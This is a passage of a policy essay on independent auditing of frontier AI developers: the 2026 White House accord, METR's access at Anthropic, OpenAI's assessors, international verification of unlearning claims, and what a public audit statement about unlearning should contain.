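On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The companies promise to monitor their models for dangers, including biological and chemical threats, and to have an outside auditor or evaluator assess whether their controls work. The accord names no common auditor or test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company decides what its auditor may see and publish.

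Anthropic has given the most detail. In October it gave six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, nearly the same access as its own staff. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing a TechCrunch report, says they have laptops, desks and internal tools much like those of the company's own risk teams. METR can publish without permission. Anthropic may ask it to remove information in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR may then describe the kind of information it removed and say whether it agrees with the removal. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) says Anthropic can require redactions, which would be a much stronger power than a right to ask for them.

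METR is the only organization in the top tier of a three-tier system. SecureBio, which knows far more about dangerous biology, is in the lowest tier, where it carries out narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish the results. There may be good security reasons for this restriction, since a biology report is more likely to contain something harmful than a report on management. But if SecureBio found that a model still had knowledge its developer claimed to have removed, the developer could block publication of the finding. A better rule would let the developer or the custodian redact hazardous details but not the verdict.

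OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the assessors as credible partners but argues that the agreements fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access.

None of these laws and promises appears to mention unlearning, and none requires a custodian to give anyone access to a forget set. An auditor who wanted to check a removal claim in 2028 could use the Illinois access rules to examine the developer's records and the model, but would need a separate contract with the custodian to examine the forget set.

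### Checking a claim made by another country

Governments might agree to keep weapons knowledge out of their AI models, and would then want to check on each other. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how the United States and China could verify compliance with AI agreements in general. They assume that the country under inspection could use a state's resources to cheat.

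Scher and Thiergart suggest re-running part of the declared computations in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak. This would work better for unlearning than for training a model from scratch. An update like RMU is short, so the inspectors could repeat all of it and compare the resulting weights with the declared ones. Both sides would have to agree on hardware and settings that give identical results. They would also have to build the data centre, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

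The inspectors would need the forget set too, and disclosing it would be a bigger problem than in a domestic audit. A government's list of the most dangerous biology reveals what its own scientists have worked out, so neither side seems likely to hand one over. Each side could instead test the other's model with its own secret questions, in an enclave that releases only a score. Scher and Thiergart see promise in enclaves for evaluations between states, but warn that existing chips may not withstand a determined government. The questioner would also learn something from the score about what its rival's scientists know, if they had trained the model on their own work.

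Scher and Thiergart think physical inspection can often substitute for missing technology, and they rate interviews and whistleblower programmes highly. A scientist who helped compile a forget set could reveal that her superiors told her to leave out the best protocols, something no proof or enclave would show. Scher and Thiergart conclude that verification is probably feasible with enough political will, but that the vast majority of the methods they describe need years of research first. States have little to build on in biology because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system.

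### Whether a public summary can earn trust

Anthropic argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives outsiders deep access and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic proposes that every frontier developer engage at least one qualified evaluator to publish a review. On this view, the public doesn't need to see the evidence if it has good reason to trust the people who did.

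In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs supports the METR arrangement but says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established practice. In his experience, two auditors in a large organisation find real problems in the parts they have time to examine, but they don't reach the rest. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, says expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

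A separate complaint is that review procedures are secret. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to give the government a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in a draft. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates urged the president to publish the confidential framework for these reviews.

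The advocates have the stronger case on procedure, because publishing a pass mark or the rules for choosing an auditor can't hurt people the way a leaked virus protocol can. The evidence itself sometimes has to stay secret, and readers then have to consider whether they would have heard about a bad result. Under METR's terms, they probably would. If the developer can veto publication, they can't tell a bad result from an audit that never happened. Announcing every audit in advance would help, because readers could then hold a missing result against the developer.

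### What a public statement should contain

The Illinois and California laws already require parts of a good audit statement. The parts specific to unlearning are missing:

| Content | Already required by |
|---|---|
| The auditors and their conflicts of interest | Illinois |
| The method and the kind of information reviewed | Illinois |
| Matters not assessed and gaps in access | California |
| The reason for each redaction | Illinois |
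| Whether each finding concerns the procedure or the outcome | Neither |
| A hash of the audited weights, and any filters around them | Neither |
| Who compiled the forget set, its signed root and the result of sampling it | Neither |
| Scores for the original, unlearned and control models, before and after retraining | Neither |
| The number of test runs, including failures | Neither |

For an imaginary model, the central passage might look like this:

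> The developer ran the agreed update on 24,500 documents that a government laboratory had compiled and signed. A cleared expert opened 59 of them at random and found all of them relevant. On 900 undisclosed questions, the original model scored 70%, the unlearned model 31% and a model that never had the knowledge 30%. We then retrained each model on four fifths of the questions and tested it on the rest, rotating until we had tested every question. The scores were then 66%, 48% and 31%, so the unlearned model recovered about half of the knowledge. We confirm that the developer carried out the procedure, but not that the model lacks the knowledge.

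The passage does not name a subject, and readers can learn almost nothing about any document from its six scores. A reader who saw only the drop from 70% to 31% would have concluded that the removal had worked.
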